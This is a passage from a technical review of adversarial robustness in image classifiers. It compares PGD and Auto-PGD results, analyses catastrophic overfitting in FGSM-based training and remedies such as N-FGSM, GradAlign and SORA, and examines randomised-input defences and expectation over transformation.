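| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 62.02% | 69.35% | +7.33 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 59.05% | 70.09% | +11.04 |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 59.61% | 58.38% | −1.23 |

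Both groups ran Auto-PGD on Carmon2019 but report very different accuracies. Croce and Hein report 61.47% with five starts of 100 steps, and 61.74% with a single start. Doldo and colleagues report 69.35%, so for at least 788 of the 10,000 test images, their attack missed adversarial versions that Croce and Hein's attack found.

The settings do not explain this difference of nearly eight percentage points, and chance in the random starts could not account for it. Both groups used a budget of 8/255, the cross-entropy loss and five random starts, and both found a clean accuracy of 89.69%. The number of steps that Doldo and colleagues report works out at exactly 500 per surviving image, as in Croce and Hein's test. The fixed-step results agree closely, at 62.02% and 61.86%.

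The problem is therefore probably in how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD or counted its successes. They used Croce and Hein's published code, but a different software version or a mistake in connecting the code to the network could have weakened the attack. Doldo and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

The other three large gaps may have the same cause, but they have no second measurement to check against. Neither the architecture nor the frequency of loops explains the pattern, since PGD looped often on both XCiT-L12 networks, yet Auto-PGD was slightly better than PGD on the CIFAR-100 network and 11 points worse on the CIFAR-10 one. On the three networks without a large gap, the attacks differed by at most 1.23 points, with Auto-PGD better on two and fixed-step PGD better on one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a fixed step size is stronger, and the two attacks seem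 to be close on most adversarially trained networks.

Doldo and colleagues also object that the original comparison wasted steps. Croce and Hein gave fixed-step PGD five starts of 100 steps each, but an attack that loops after 35 steps gains nothing from the other 65. Restarting from a new random point as soon as a loop appears would be fairer. When Doldo and colleagues tested this, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with a single run that stopped at its first loop. The objection is sound, but on Carmon2019 restarting this way left accuracy at 61.92%, about the same as Croce and Hein's fixed-step attack.

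### Random restarts and random step sizes

Restarting from a new random point helps much more on some networks than on others. In their paper on the boundary attack, Croce and Hein ran PGD on the first 1,000 test images with up to 100 starts, each with 150 steps of size ε/10.

| Network | Budget (ε) | 1 start | 10 starts | 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, MNIST | 0.3 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
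| Adversarially trained, MNIST | 0.35 | 32.1% | 19.3% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 30.5% | 30.0% | 29.6% |

Restarts made the largest difference on the MNIST network at a budget of 0.35, slightly above the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used in training it. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 99 extra starts lowered accuracy by less than one point. One run of the boundary attack left accuracy at 23.8%, so PGD had missed many adversarial images. The boundary attack estimates where the nearest decision boundary is and moves towards it, so it needs no step size. It also follows differences between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss, so the comparison does not show whether PGD missed those images because of its loss or its fixed step size.

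*WITCHcraft* adds randomness within a single run. At each step, it gives every pixel its own step size, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2a, where a is the average. Different pixels then land at different distances from a peak, and the attack is very unlikely to return to exactly the same image.

On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, random step sizes lowered accuracy from PGD's 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps. With 100 steps, accuracy was 45.29% under PGD and 45.20% with random step sizes, a difference of nine images. Ten restarts of 20-step PGD lowered accuracy to 45.21%, so 100 random steps matched the restarts with half as many gradients, but 100 steps of ordinary PGD came close too. On MNIST, the advantage of random step sizes persisted at higher step counts. Accuracy was 91.68% after 100 random steps, lower than the 91.91% after 500 steps of PGD, and 500 random steps lowered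 it to 91.00%.

*WITCHcraft* attributes the gain to better exploration of the box, since random steps can free an attack from a small peak or a loop. The gain is less likely to come from the image moving a shorter distance overall. On an image with 3,072 coordinates, the average of the random step sizes varies by only about 1%, so when a is small enough that clipping rarely matters, the image moves as far as it would under ordinary PGD. Random step sizes of this kind will not prevent thousands of pixels from overshooting together.

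The results for a single run of 100 steps on this CIFAR-10 network also allow a rough comparison with Auto-PGD, which left accuracy at 44.75% in Croce and Hein's tests. That is 0.45 points lower than with *WITCHcraft*, but Auto-PGD had a slightly larger budget, 8/255 (about 0.0314) rather than 0.031. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the restart table, accuracy under one PGD run fell by 3.75 points for each extra 1/255 of budget. At that rate, the difference in budget would account for about 0.36 of the 0.45 points.

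### What successive gradients reveal

If the gradient changes direction sharply from one step to the next, the attack may be stepping over features of the loss. Durgule measured these changes during 20-step PGD attacks on three copies of a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST. One copy was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each copy, Durgule recorded one randomly started attack on each of 3,000 correctly classified images. The main analysis uses attacks with a budget of 0.1.

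At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Yet the two networks had similar robust accuracies at this attack budget, 72.98% and 75.26%. A gradient that changes direction quickly therefore does not by itself indicate a weak network. It could indicate that the attack is weak and the second network's accuracy is overstated, but Durgule did not test this with a different kind of attack.

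A high cosine similarity between successive gradient signs doesn't show that an attack is making progress. In Doldo and colleagues' loop on Carmon2019, the similarity was about 0.7, but the attack was making no progress. Coordinates at their limits contribute to the similarity even though they can't move any farther. It would be more useful to measure, among the coordinates still free to move, the share whose gradient changes sign at each step.

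Durgule also argues that the average loss during an attack is a poor guide to robustness. The two adversarially trained networks ended with average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. But Durgule recorded those losses at a budget of 0.1, where the two accuracies differ by just over two percentage points, so one would expect similar losses. To support the argument, Durgule would need loss curves from the larger budget.

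For the same reason, the number of steps before the first error can't separate these two networks as clearly as Durgule suggests. At a budget of 0.1, about 85% of the correctly classified images survived the attack on one network and 89% on the other, even after three random starts. The ordinary network was plainly different, since it misclassified most of its images at the first step. The study used one small architecture, one dataset and one ratio of step size to budget, so it cannot show how these measurements would change with longer or shorter steps.

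## Experiments on networks trained against one large step

Training on FGSM examples can directly produce curvature that makes a long step fail, whereas in an ordinary network such curvature arises only by accident. For each batch of images, the trainer changes the parameters to lower the loss at the points where the FGSM steps end, regardless of the loss elsewhere in the box.

### How training on the full step can bend the loss

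The update can lower the loss at the end of the step by flattening the loss throughout the box, as intended. It can also do this by leaving a steep rise near the image and bending the loss back down before the step ends.

Suppose the budget is 8/255 and the loss along the FGSM direction rises by a(t − t²/8), with t again in units of 1/255. The rise is zero at t = 8 for any a, but it peaks at t = 4, where it equals 2a. The peak is 1 when a = 0.5 and 4 when a = 2. The clean loss and the loss at the full step are the same in both cases, so training on those two points does nothing to stop a from growing. The resulting network would look robust to FGSM with a step of 8/255 but would fail with a step of 4/255.

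If the loss curves downward slightly more, the attacked image has a lower loss than the clean one. Teymourian and colleagues argue that training on such images makes the problem worse, because it enlarges the correctly classified region around the end of the step rather than around the clean image.

### Label leaking and the small random step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described an early form of this failure, which they called label leaking, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Some networks they trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so a network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. The paper recommends testing with attacks that do not use the correct label.

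A bent loss can occur without label leaking, but some results are hard to explain unless labels leak. Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with FGSM on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Its accuracy was 36.6% on clean images, 88.2% under FGSM and 0.01% under PGD. The network therefore misclassified at least 51.6% of the images when they were clean but classified them correctly after the FGSM attack. If the loss had only risen and then returned to its clean value, the network would still have misclassified these images. The extra information about the correct class almost certainly came from the perturbation.

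Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that single-step training can leave the loss sharply curved very close to the data, so that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the box. A small random first step takes the attack out of this region. Their attack, R+FGSM, moves every coordinate by ε − α in a random direction, computes the gradient there and then takes a sign step of size α. The two moves add up to at most ε, so the attack stays within the budget without clipping.

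R+FGSM's success does not show whether FGSM failed because of a misleading gradient or because of overshoot. With α = ε/2, a coordinate moves by the full ε if the random sign agrees with the gradient's and returns to its original value if it does not. The average movement in the direction of the gradient's sign is therefore ε/2. On the curve a(t − t²/8), R+FGSM would land at the peak on average even if the random step left every gradient sign unchanged.

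Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with R+FGSM. According to de Jorge and colleagues, they reported no improvement over FGSM training, and both kinds of network remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, observed that robustness can vanish within a single pass through the training data and called this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single step had been nearly as good an attack as PGD.

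Gradient alignment, the agreement in direction between gradients in the box, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The perturbations found by FGSM and PGD also stopped pointing in similar directions. The timing depends on the training schedule. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) reports the same collapse around epoch 13 with a different schedule.

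FGSM works early in training because gradient alignment starts high. Alignment was 0.85 in a ResNet-18 with random initial weights, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that it cannot start below 0.5 in a one-layer convolutional network with very many filters and image patches. The curvature that later makes FGSM fail must therefore develop during training.

The collapse also occurred at a budget of 10/255 in a network with only four filters, which was small enough to inspect for the cause. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

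On a clean image, most of this filter's outputs were negative, so their ReLU units were off and contributed nothing to the gradient. Adding a little random noise switched on nearly half of the units. This could plausibly cause overshoot, because such units could also switch on partway along an FGSM step. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion used random noise rather than FGSM steps in this experiment, and they could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

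### Shorter steps that work where the full step fails

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) found that collapsed networks were robust to large perturbations but misclassified images with smaller ones. They called this decision boundary distortion. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found the same pattern by drawing cross-sections of the decision boundary. After the collapse, a new boundary appeared along the FGSM direction, and small steps fooled the network more often than the full step.

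Teymourian and colleagues measured the effect across many budgets and called it epsilon overfitting. The table compares two of their CIFAR-10 networks, both PreActResNet-18s trained with a budget of 8/255. One was trained with FGSM and had collapsed, and the other was trained with ten-step PGD.

| Test budget (ε, in 1/255) | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
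|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

The collapsed network misclassified at least 53.2% of the images at a budget of 3 but classified those same images correctly at 5. Apart from any effect of clipping pixel values at black and white, this is direct evidence of overshoot. The same calculation gave only 1.5% for the ordinary ResNet50 tested on Imagenette. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell with every increase in budget.

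FGSM also failed for reasons that can't be determined from the curve. At a budget of 3, accuracy was 38.17% under FGSM and 0.19% under PGD, so at least 37.98% of the images had an adversarial version inside that small box that FGSM missed. FGSM may have overshot before reaching 3 or moved in a poor direction. The second explanation is plausible because gradient alignment is near zero after a collapse.

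Teymourian and colleagues suggest that the network can memorise the exact size of the training step. Their table fits this only loosely, because accuracy is far higher at a perturbation of 5 than at 9, even though 9 is closer to the training step of 8. In a separate experiment, training with larger budgets moved the peak in FGSM accuracy to larger perturbations, which links the effect to training more convincingly.

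Plots of the loss around images from CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets showed distortions with no consistent pattern in ordinary networks. In collapsed networks, the plots for all three datasets had a bump close to the clean image and flattened out farther along the FGSM direction. In the opposite direction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was high at a distance of 2 and dropped sharply at 6, so the loss was badly curved on both sides of the image.

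A single-step attack can also become weak because its step is too short. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained networks with one step of DeepFool, an attack that uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. These networks also overfitted catastrophically, but because the attack had started to produce perturbations that were too small. No new boundary appeared along the step, and larger perturbations still worked better than small ones. Catastrophic overfitting is therefore a general failure of the training attack, and with FGSM it takes the form of overshoot.

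Kim, Lee and Lee used their finding to change the training step. Their method tests several fractions of the FGSM step on each image and trains on the smallest one that causes an error. On the curve from the earlier example, 0.5t − 0.05t², with a budget of 8 divided into quarters, it would choose 4, because the classifier is right at 2 and wrong at 4. The search needs extra passes through the network for every batch, and de Jorge and colleagues found that the method did not always prevent collapse in their experiments.

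Coordinates with tiny gradients might also cause the downturn. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy in *ZeroGrad*, which leaves such coordinates unchanged during training. Teymourian and colleagues found that it prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18 but not with the wider WideResNet-28, whose accuracy under PGD was 0.01%. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.9% to 16.4% as they raised the threshold for leaving a coordinate unchanged. Tiny gradients may therefore contribute, but leaving coordinates unchanged also shortens the step, and no control separated the two effects.

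### How far a random start helps

Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed a remedy that needs less computation, in which each training attack has a random start and a single clipped step of 1.25ε. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, FGSM training without noise worked up to a perturbation budget of 6/255. With the random start it worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%.

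The limit is less stable than it appears from these figures, because whether random-start training works at 8/255 depends on the architecture and partly on chance. De Jorge and colleagues report that it already failed at this budget on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Teymourian and colleagues trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with three runs each. Average accuracy under PGD was 47.2% for PreActResNet-18, 31.0% for SENet-18, 16.0% for ResNet-18 and 0.1% for WideResNet-28. The standard deviations for SENet-18 and ResNet-18 were about 22 points, as one would expect if one of the three SENet-18 runs and two of the three ResNet-18 runs had collapsed.

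Noise may even have caused a collapse on ImageNet. At a budget of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw PGD accuracy and gradient alignment drop after three epochs of random-start training, but not in training with plain FGSM. They lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with different random seeds, so the drop may have come from an unlucky run.

### Whether noise only shortens the step

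Wong, Rice and Kolter thought the random start helped by making the training examples more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead attributed its benefit to the shorter perturbations it produces. At a budget of 8/255, the random start and clipping reduce the root-mean-square change per pixel to about 7/255, so they trained another network with a plain FGSM step of 7/255 and no randomness.

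The shorter step and the random start performed almost equally. Against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, accuracy was 45.35% for training with the shorter step and 45.60% with the random start, compared with 36.35% with a full step of 8/255. All three figures come from early stopping, which uses a copy of the network saved before any collapse.

Because this comparison used early stopping, it shows that a shorter step can produce an equally robust network before a collapse, but not that shortening the step prevents collapse as well as noise does. Training with a step of 7/255 is the same as ordinary FGSM training at a budget of 7/255, which is just outside the range where FGSM training was reliable in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own sweep.

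In the sweep, noise seems to give some extra protection. Random-start training still worked at a budget of 9/255, where the root-mean-square change is about 8/255 and the average advance along the gradient signs is about 7.7/255. Both are larger than 7/255, a step size at which training without noise was unreliable.

To test whether diversity matters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also changed PGD training so that every perturbation ended at a corner of the box. Accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training does not need examples from the interior if the search is good. But PGD can still reach many different corners, and because it recomputes the gradient, it can avoid a corner where training has made the loss curve downward. The experiment therefore does not show that variety is useless to a method that takes only one step.

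Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, suggests that the underlying problem is curvature. It penalises low gradient alignment in the training loss. FGSM training with this penalty, the full step and no random start avoided collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but took about three times as long. Teymourian and colleagues could not make GradAlign work on PathMNIST, where accuracy under PGD stayed below 9% at all five penalty strengths they tried.

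### Long perturbations that do not cause collapse

N-FGSM adds wide noise, takes a full step and doesn't clip the result, so its perturbations are longer than FGSM's. This makes it the clearest counterexample to the view that noise only shortens the step. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, a random change to the training image before the attack. In their tests at 8/255, clipping the perturbation made the network less robust, especially when the noise was strong. Without clipping, larger budgets required stronger noise to prevent collapse.

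Two other groups found similar benefits. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli removed the clipping from random-start training, which raised accuracy under PGD from 43.57% to 47.56% at 8/255 and let the training work up to 11/255 instead of 8/255. Teymourian and colleagues trained N-FGSM networks on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and measured 29.2% accuracy under PGD. The root-mean-square change in that training is about 24/255 before clipping at black and white. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, training with a noiseless step less than a third that size was already unreliable.

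Teymourian and colleagues also varied N-FGSM's noise and step size separately, with a budget of 8/255, on PathMNIST, where collapse is more common. The table adds the root-mean-square change per pixel, calculated without clipping at black and white.

| Noise range (± this value) | Step size (α) | Root-mean-square change | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 1.15ε | 0.82% |
| 2ε | ε | 1.53ε | 18.84% |
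| 3ε | ε | 2.00ε | 20.59% |
| 2ε | 2ε | 2.31ε | 1.15% |
| 3ε | 2ε | 2.65ε | 4.45% |
| 2ε | 0.75ε | 1.38ε | 27.61% |
| 2ε | 0.5ε | 1.26ε | 37.08% |

More noise raised accuracy at a fixed step size, even though it lengthened the perturbation. A shorter step also raised accuracy when the noise was unchanged. The size of the step relative to the noise predicts these results better than the total length of the perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were therefore right that a shorter gradient step helps, but noise also helps independently of step size.

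That benefit could come from more varied training examples or from the effect of noise on the network. De Jorge and colleagues favour the effect of noise. They found that the loss surface after N-FGSM training was smooth and similar to GradAlign's, and suggest that strong noise implicitly regularises the loss. Teymourian and colleagues argue that varied perturbations prevent the network from lowering the loss at only one distance. These explanations are compatible, because training a network to classify many points along and around the FGSM direction leaves less room for a narrow bend in the loss surface.

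A shorter step reduces robustness when the network is not about to collapse. On CIFAR-10, shortening N-FGSM's step from ε to 0.5ε lowered accuracy under PGD from 48.73% to 39.84%.

### How SORA chooses its step size

Teymourian and colleagues designed SORA to shorten the step only when the loss curves down. It uses the quadratic model of the loss. If g is the gradient before a step of size α, g′ the gradient after it and s the vector of signs of g, the step that reaches the peak is

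α* = α / (1 − sᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

The fraction sᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. On the worked curve 0.5t − 0.05t², the slope is 0.5 at the start and −0.3 at t = 8, so the fraction is −0.6. The formula gives 8/1.6 = 5, which is where the loss peaks. If the fraction is 1 or more, the loss does not curve down and SORA uses its largest allowed step, 2ε.

Training already computes g for the attack, and g′ takes almost no extra computation because the parameter update runs backpropagation on the attacked image anyway. SORA keeps a running average of the fraction and uses it to choose the step size for the next batch. For stability, it also replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 on the 0–1 scale. The attack starts from uniform noise and gives each pixel its own random step between zero and α*. SORA does not clip the result to the budget.

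With these changes, SORA is no longer aimed exactly at the peak. On the worked curve, the average advance would settle at about 3.6/255, where the fraction is about 0.29 and α* is about 7.1/255. This is short of the peak at 5/255 but inside the range where the classifier is wrong.

A related measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between the gradients before and after the step. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Teymourian and colleagues say it gives earlier warning of collapse than other measures, but gradient alignment began to fall at the same time in that run. A clearer advantage of PertAlign is that computing it requires no extra passes through the network.

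### SORA's results and controls

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, the combination of attacks that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD. Each figure is an average of three runs at a budget of 8/255. The last two columns show networks trained with two and ten steps of PGD.

| Images and network | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 43.95% | 43.83% | 42.30% | 46.15% |
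| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 45.26% | 44.96% | 42.69% | 47.17% |
| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 1.90% | 35.54% | 40.84% | 50.70% |
| PathMNIST, SENet-18 | 18.98% | 34.76% | 43.50% | 46.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28 | 16.58% | 14.31% | – | – |

SORA matches N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and is far better on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues call it the only fast method that consistently matches or beats the best results, but this is too strong. N-FGSM was better on Tiny ImageNet with WideResNet-28. ELLE, a slower method that penalises departures from local linearity, reached 39.88% on PathMNIST with SENet-18, about five points above SORA. Two-step PGD also beat SORA on PathMNIST. It computes a second gradient during the attack, whereas SORA estimates the right step length from previous batches, and it needs three forward and three backward passes per batch instead of two of each.

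On CIFAR-10, SORA used its largest step almost throughout training, so the adaptive rule had little effect. Without the rule, the average advance is ε and the root-mean-square change is about 1.29ε. The latter is larger than FGSM's perturbation, yet SORA did not collapse on any of the four architectures, including WideResNet-28, where random-start training failed completely. Noise and varied steps seem to be enough to prevent collapse here, as they are in N-FGSM.

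PathMNIST gives the opposite result. Teymourian and colleagues removed parts of SORA one at a time:

| Version of SORA | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| Without random step sizes for each pixel | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
| With a clamped step size | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
| Without the adaptive step size | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

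They take these results as evidence that variable step sizes matter. But removing the random step sizes for each pixel lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.21 points, much less than the 1.66-point standard deviation between full runs. The large loss came from removing the adaptive step size. Removing it makes the step vary less during training, but also makes the step longer whenever the adaptive rule would have shortened it. The ablation did not include a fixed step equal to SORA's average step, which would separate these two effects.

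Results with different values of the constant in the numerator suggest that step length matters. With a constant of 0.02, SORA shortens its step when the slope at the end falls below about 68% of the slope at the start, but with 0.05 it does so only below about 20%. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%. Both versions kept the random start and the random step for each pixel, so randomness was not enough to protect the network when the steps stayed long.

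The size of SORA's advantage on PathMNIST is also uncertain because Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to choose this constant and the speed of the running average, but mostly ran the competing methods with settings recommended for other images. Tuning raised N-FGSM's accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, and ELLE's from 40.52% to 44.21%, slightly above SORA's three-run average of 43.56%. However, the tuned settings made both methods worse on CIFAR-10, while SORA used the same settings on both datasets.

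Vision transformers may be less prone to collapse, but it can still happen. Teymourian and colleagues trained small ones with plain FGSM at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 25.41% under FGSM and 25.39% under PGD, so the full step was about as effective an attack as ten shorter ones. On PathMNIST, accuracy was 82.40% under FGSM but 8.15% under PGD, and only 56.96% on clean images.

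## Tests of classifiers that randomise their input

Most tests of classifiers that randomise their input measure only whether the defence stops attacks. Few studies run the same attack at several budgets or step sizes, both with and without the randomness, which is necessary to learn about overshoot.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed a defence that needs no retraining. It resizes a 299×299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame of zeros. An image of size r has (332 − r)² possible positions, so there are 12,528 patterns across all sizes. They tested four networks on 5,000 ImageNet images that all four classified correctly. With randomisation, accuracy on the clean images was between 97.3% and 99.3%.

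The attacker's knowledge varied across three settings:

- In the vanilla attack, the attacker ignores the randomisation and attacks the original network.
- In the single-pattern attack, the attacker places the unresized image in the centre of the frame and attacks the network with that pattern.
- In the ensemble-pattern attack, the attacker looks for one perturbation that works on 21 fixed patterns, which cover five sizes and up to five positions for each size. This takes much more computation, so Xie and colleagues used only 500 images.

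In each setting, the defended classifier then drew its own random patterns. The attacks were FGSM, with budgets of 2, 5 and 10 on the 0–255 scale, and two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The iterative attacks search for the change with the smallest Euclidean length that causes an error, and they had no fixed budget in these tests.

The table gives accuracies for an ordinary Inception v3 and for an Inception-ResNet v2 trained on single-step attacks computed on several networks.

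| Network and attack | No randomisation | Vanilla attack | Single pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, FGSM, ε = 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| Inception v3, FGSM, ε = 5 | 31.1% | 54.5% | 53.9% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, FGSM, ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| Inception v3, DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Inception v3, Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
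| Adversarially trained, FGSM, ε = 2 | 84.4% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 88.9% |
| Adversarially trained, FGSM, ε = 5 | 87.4% | 94.5% | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| Adversarially trained, FGSM, ε = 10 | 90.2% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 87.9% |
| Adversarially trained, DeepFool | 0.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
| Adversarially trained, Carlini–Wagner | 0.9% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

Randomisation weakened the iterative attacks far more than FGSM. Both iterative attacks fooled Inception v3 on every image when the input was not randomised. With randomisation, their vanilla versions fooled the network on at most 3.1% of images, hardly more than the 2.7% it misclassified without an attack, while FGSM with a budget of 10 still fooled it on 47.6%.

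### Whether iterative attacks fit one draw too closely

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, the usual explanation for why iterative attacks transfer poorly between networks. If they are right, the perturbation fits one size and position of the image too closely.

One test used images of 330×330 pixels, which fit into a 331×331 frame in only four positions. The attacker used three of the positions and the classifier used the fourth. On Inception v3, accuracy under DeepFool was 0.9% on the attacker's three positions and 97.2% on the fourth. Under FGSM with a budget of 10, accuracy rose only from 34.5% on the attacker's positions to 38.8% on the fourth. Shifting the image by one pixel therefore made almost all of DeepFool's perturbations ineffective.

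However, DeepFool's perturbations may be fragile because they are small. The attack stops just past the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push the image back. Another of their tests supports this explanation. When the classifier randomly changed only the brightness of each image, accuracy on Inception v3 rose from 0% to 79.4% under DeepFool, but only from 33.2% to 34.9% under FGSM with a budget of 2. Changing the brightness leaves every pixel in place and, apart from clipping, does not alter the pattern of the perturbation. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) similarly note that rounding the pixel values can be enough to defeat an older attack that also looks for the smallest change.

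A fairer test gives both kinds of attack the same budget. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, did this for segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions under attack, as a percentage of the overlap on clean images. The budget was 8, and the iterative attack took ten steps of 1.

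| Attack and image size used to compute it | Overlap at full size | Overlap at three-quarters size |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, full size | 37.7% | 62.2% |
| Iterative, full size | 15.5% | 89.9% |
| FGSM, three sizes together | 37.2% | 50.8% |
| Iterative, three sizes together | 16.8% | 20.4% |

The iterative attack was stronger than FGSM at the image size it was computed for, but weaker at another size. When the attacker computed it on three sizes together, it worked well at both. So iterative attacks fit one version of the image too closely, even with the same budget as FGSM. But the two attacks differed in their aims as well as their number of steps, since this iterative attack aimed for the least likely class while FGSM only moved away from the correct one.

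### FGSM at several budgets with and without randomisation

The FGSM results of Xie and colleagues are the most direct evidence on how randomisation affects overshoot. On their adversarially trained network, FGSM weakened as the budget grew. The network misclassified at least 290 of the images (5.8%) at a budget of 2 but classified them correctly at 10. Apart from any effect of clipping, this is overshoot. The next table shows what happened to this pattern when they changed the images used to compute or test the attack.

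| Attack computed on | Tested on | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | Same | 5,000 | 84.4% | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| Original image | Random brightness | 5,000 | 85.0% | 87.6% | 90.4% |
| Original image | Random resizing and padding | 5,000 | 95.7% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| 330-pixel image | Same | 500 | 87.6% | 91.2% | 94.8% |
| 330-pixel image | Enlarged to 331 pixels | 500 | 97.2% | 96.6% | 95.2% |
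| Three positions, one pixel apart | Same | 500 | 88.2% | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| 21 patterns | Same | 500 | 86.2% | 85.8% | 86.6% |
| 21 patterns | Random resizing and padding | 500 | 88.9% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

With random resizing and padding, accuracy no longer rose with the budget. But when the attacker ignored the defence, FGSM still fooled the randomised classifier less often than the original network, on 5.7% of images compared with 9.8% at a budget of 10.

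Enlarging every image by one pixel, without any randomness, also removed the rise, while randomly changing the brightness had almost no effect, so randomness itself does not explain why the rise disappeared. The rise seems to depend on how the loss changes along the network's own gradient at one exact image size. It disappears when the attacked image reaches the network in a different form. Similarly, FGSM images computed on Inception v3 kept getting more effective against ResNet-152.

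The last two rows differ because the attacker accounts for the randomisation. When FGSM had to work on 21 patterns at once, accuracy stayed almost level as the budget grew. At a budget of 10, the attack succeeded on 13.4% of its own patterns, compared with 5.2% when the attacker used only one image size. Three positions a pixel apart did not vary enough to produce this improvement.

At a budget of 2, plain FGSM fooled the original network 15.6% of the time, while the 21-pattern attack fooled the randomised network 11.1% of the time. At a budget of 10, the 21-pattern attack succeeded more often, at 12.1% against 9.8% for plain FGSM. This is what one would expect if averaging over random changes weakens short steps and corrects long ones that overshoot.

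The evidence is thin, however. With 500 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the plain attack used a larger set of images. On Inception v3 the two attacks were nearly equal at a budget of 10, and on the other two ordinary networks plain FGSM still did better. The experiment also does not show whether the 21 patterns smoothed away narrow features of the loss or improved the direction of the step in another way. Xie and colleagues could not repeat the comparison for different values of α, because neither of their iterative attacks has a fixed sign step.

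### How an attacker averages over the randomness

Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids the problem by sampling a few patterns at a time. One step works as follows:

1. The attacker draws n random transformations from the distribution that the defender uses.
2. The attacker applies each one to the current attacked image and computes the classifier's loss.
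3. Backpropagation carries each gradient back through the network and then through the transformation, so that it refers to the pixels of the original image. For padding, this means discarding the gradient in the frame. For resizing, it means passing each pixel's gradient back to the original pixels that contributed to it.
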